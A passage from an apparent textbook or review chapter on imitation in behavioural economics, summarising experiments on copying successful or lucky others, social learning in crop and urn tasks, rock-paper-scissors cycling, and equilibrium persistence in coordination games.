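| Both | 591 | 691 | 26.5% | 1.6 percentage points |
| Rivals in own market | 205 | 605 | 33.1% | 5.5 percentage points |

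Profits came out in the predicted order, but they varied far less than in the simulations. One reason is that subjects often tried an action that nobody they could see had just used. Experimenting was sensible because they didn't know the payoffs, but they did it far more than rarely.

The last column, which covers only subjects who switched, supports rules in which the size of the difference matters, as in proportional imitation, and counts against imitate-if-better. One weakness is that the regressions explain less than 9 per cent of the variation in whether switchers copied the best action. Subjects also differed a great deal. About a tenth either copied the best action or kept their own in more than 80 per cent of their choices, while others imitated no more often than expected by chance.

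Only 8.3 per cent of choices were switches to an action that had done worse than the subject's own, compared with 16 per cent for simulated subjects who chose at random. This seems to conflict with Traulsen's experiment, in which subjects often copied equal or worse performers, but the number of actions probably explains much of the difference. A subject who switches on a whim between two actions moves to the one her neighbours are using, so she seems to have copied them. With five actions, she will often choose one that nobody in view has used, which counts as experimentation.

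### Copying the lucky

In the market game, payoffs depended only on what the three firms chose. When luck also affects payoffs, the most successful person may be the least worth copying. Offerman and Schotter tested this in *Imitation and luck* (2009) by having subjects make a risky decision after looking at others who had already faced the same problem, ranked by how well they had done. Subjects tended to copy the most successful, although this was not the best policy in any of the tasks. According to an earlier version, *Imitation and luck* (2007), they mostly chose to look at lucky risk-takers, even though other people's choices would have given them more useful information.

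One task was a takeover game. In its standard form, a firm is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50% more to a bidder, who doesn't know the value. If she bids 60, the owner sells only if the firm is worth less than 60 to him. Such a firm is worth 30 to him on average and 45 to her, so she loses an average of 15 per purchase. But a few people who bid 60 will, by chance, buy a firm worth nearly 60 to its owner and gain almost 30. They rise to the top of the ranking, and those who copy them bid too much. Offerman and Schotter also used a version in which people tend to bid too little, and there copying the top earners improved bids by raising them.

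In *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019) report a similar result from three experiments with 96, 208 and 381 participants. People who saw someone succeed by accident took more risks and could do worse as a result.

These subjects compared realised outcomes, but they did not compare themselves with one random person. In Schlag's gamble, imitate-if-better favoured the safe action because a random gambler usually earned nothing. People who look at the top of a ranking instead will nearly always see a gambler who won. Imitation can therefore make a population more cautious or more reckless, depending on how people find their role models.

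People can also use the evidence more carefully. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, had 163 students choose between planting wheat and potatoes over 60 rounds, in groups of four to seven. Yields varied randomly, averaging 13 for one crop and 10 for the other, and the better crop could change every 15 rounds. Students could check what each member of their group had planted and harvested in the previous round.

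The researchers fitted five learning rules to 7,900 decisions. In the rule that fitted best by far, students compared the two crops' average yields across the group and chose the crop with the higher average, but followed the majority when the averages were close. In the fitted formula, popularity accounts for about 62 per cent of the social influence when the averages differ by 0.5, but only 8 per cent when they differ by 1. Social information had about one third of the total weight, and the student's own experience had the rest.

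The design may explain why these students averaged, while Offerman and Schotter's subjects copied the most successful people. The students could see their whole group's results every round at no cost. Subjects who pick a few people from a ranking see a biased sample, and would have to correct for the luck that put those people at the top.

### Following other people's guesses

The belief models in the previous section assume that people can see who did better. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) studied how beliefs spread when people cannot see this. Their 606 subjects guessed whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, every member of a group drew a ball, and nobody found out during the game whose guesses were right.

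In one treatment, 82 subjects saw all the draws in their group of eight. In another, 152 subjects saw the draws and everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, because they were based on draws that everyone could already see. A perfect reasoner would have named the colour drawn more often, and would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time by the last round. Subjects in both treatments did worse, but those who saw the guesses were right about 5 per cent more often.

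Seeing other people's guesses helped mainly when the evidence was close. When neither colour led by more than 14 draws, subjects who saw the guesses chose the colour drawn more often 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who did not. When the lead was large, other people's guesses had almost no influence. McElreath's students likewise turned to the majority when average yields were close.

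Agranov and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini, who put people in pairs and found that seeing a partner's choices made no significant difference to the quality of guesses. Group size is a plausible explanation, since one other person's guesses cannot summarise the evidence as seven people's can.

In the waves of optimism described earlier, optimism spread under imitate-if-better even though optimists, when they won, beat people who knew the truth by only 4 to 6 per cent. If people treated such small wins as ties and followed the majority, as McElreath's students did with close averages, a rare optimist would convert few others. Neither experiment tests this directly, because the students copied crop choices rather than beliefs, and the urn subjects never saw anyone's success.

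### Cycles in the laboratory

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, tested whether the mix of strategies in a population cycles. They ran 11 sessions with eight people each. Each player earned what their strategy would get against the group's average strategy, so earnings did not depend on chance matchings. A coloured map on each screen showed what every possible mixture of strategies would currently earn. Players therefore did not need to copy anyone, so the experiment tests the predicted path of the population but not the copying rule.

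In every version of the rock-paper-scissors game, the equilibrium was a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. In one version, a win raised a player's payoff relative to a tie by more than a loss lowered it, and the replicator dynamic spirals in to the equilibrium. In the others, a loss lowered the payoff by more than a win raised it, and the replicator dynamic spirals out to the edge, where nearly everyone plays the same strategy at any one time.

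When players could adjust continuously but gradually, groups cycled around the equilibrium about ten times in three minutes, in the predicted direction. Reversing which strategy beat which also reversed the direction of the cycles. The cycles were larger in the unstable games, as theory predicts, but stayed far from the edge of the strategy space. In the stable game they shrank but didn't disappear, and groups remained about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues attribute the size of the cycles to people responding imprecisely to payoffs. The small number of players may also have contributed. By the earlier formula, the mixture among eight hawk-dove players using imitate-if-better would vary around its stable value with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

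The results were less clear when all players chose simultaneously, once every nine seconds. Cason and colleagues found significant cycles in the unstable game but not in the stable one. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes the stable-game result. It argues that the method of counting circuits contained two mathematical mistakes, and that every simultaneous treatment shows significant cycles once these are corrected. The disagreement is about how to analyse the data, so differences in experimental design cannot explain it.

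Average play does not help to detect cycles, because a population circling an equilibrium can have the same averages as one that stays there. In the stable game with gradual adjustment, players chose rock 24 per cent of the time, paper 27 and scissors 50, almost exactly the equilibrium, even though the groups kept circling it. Likewise, the 354 players in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) chose each action close to a third of the time at all five payoff levels, which matches the even mixture.

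### Which equilibrium a group reaches

In coordination games, groups tend to stay where they start. In experiments that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1991, people in groups of nine each chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. In the version closest to a stag hunt, people earned more when the group's median was high and when their own number was near it. Each group's median stayed the same from the first round to the last, even when everyone would have earned more at a higher number.

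This affects how to read Straub's experiments, in which the risk-dominant equilibrium usually prevailed. That equilibrium also prevails in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, but only in the long run. If each group keeps the equilibrium it starts near, Straub's results reflect how many groups started on each side of the threshold. In a stag hunt with a threshold of three quarters, most groups could easily start below it.

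The persistence of these groups also conflicts with the constant switching in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. Suppose people in the coordination game between standards A and B used imitate-if-better but chose at random in half of their revisions, which would make them switch spontaneously 25 per cent of the time. On average, the group would then settle at about 61 per cent B, whatever its starting point. The threshold disappears once random choices exceed about 19 per cent of revisions, so people in coordination games must choose at random in much less than half of theirs. Anyone who leaves the group's choice in these games loses money at once, whereas a cooperator who switches to defection in the prisoner's dilemma gains. A rate of experimentation measured in one game may therefore not apply to another.

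The rate can also change within a game. The behaviour of the students in Traulsen's experiment was still settling after 25 rounds, so the process had not reached a stationary state. A stationary distribution calculated from their early behaviour would not match how they behaved by the end of the session.

Even with constant rates, a session is usually too short to show how the population behaves in the long run. In the earlier stag hunt, the chance of switching in any round was 3 in 1,000 from all-stag and 1 in 1,000 from all-hare. Over 60 rounds, 84 per cent of groups starting at all-stag and 94 per cent of those starting at all-hare would never switch. Ten sessions from each starting point would produce, on average, fewer than two switches to hare and fewer than one to stag, too few to tell which equilibrium the population would favour.
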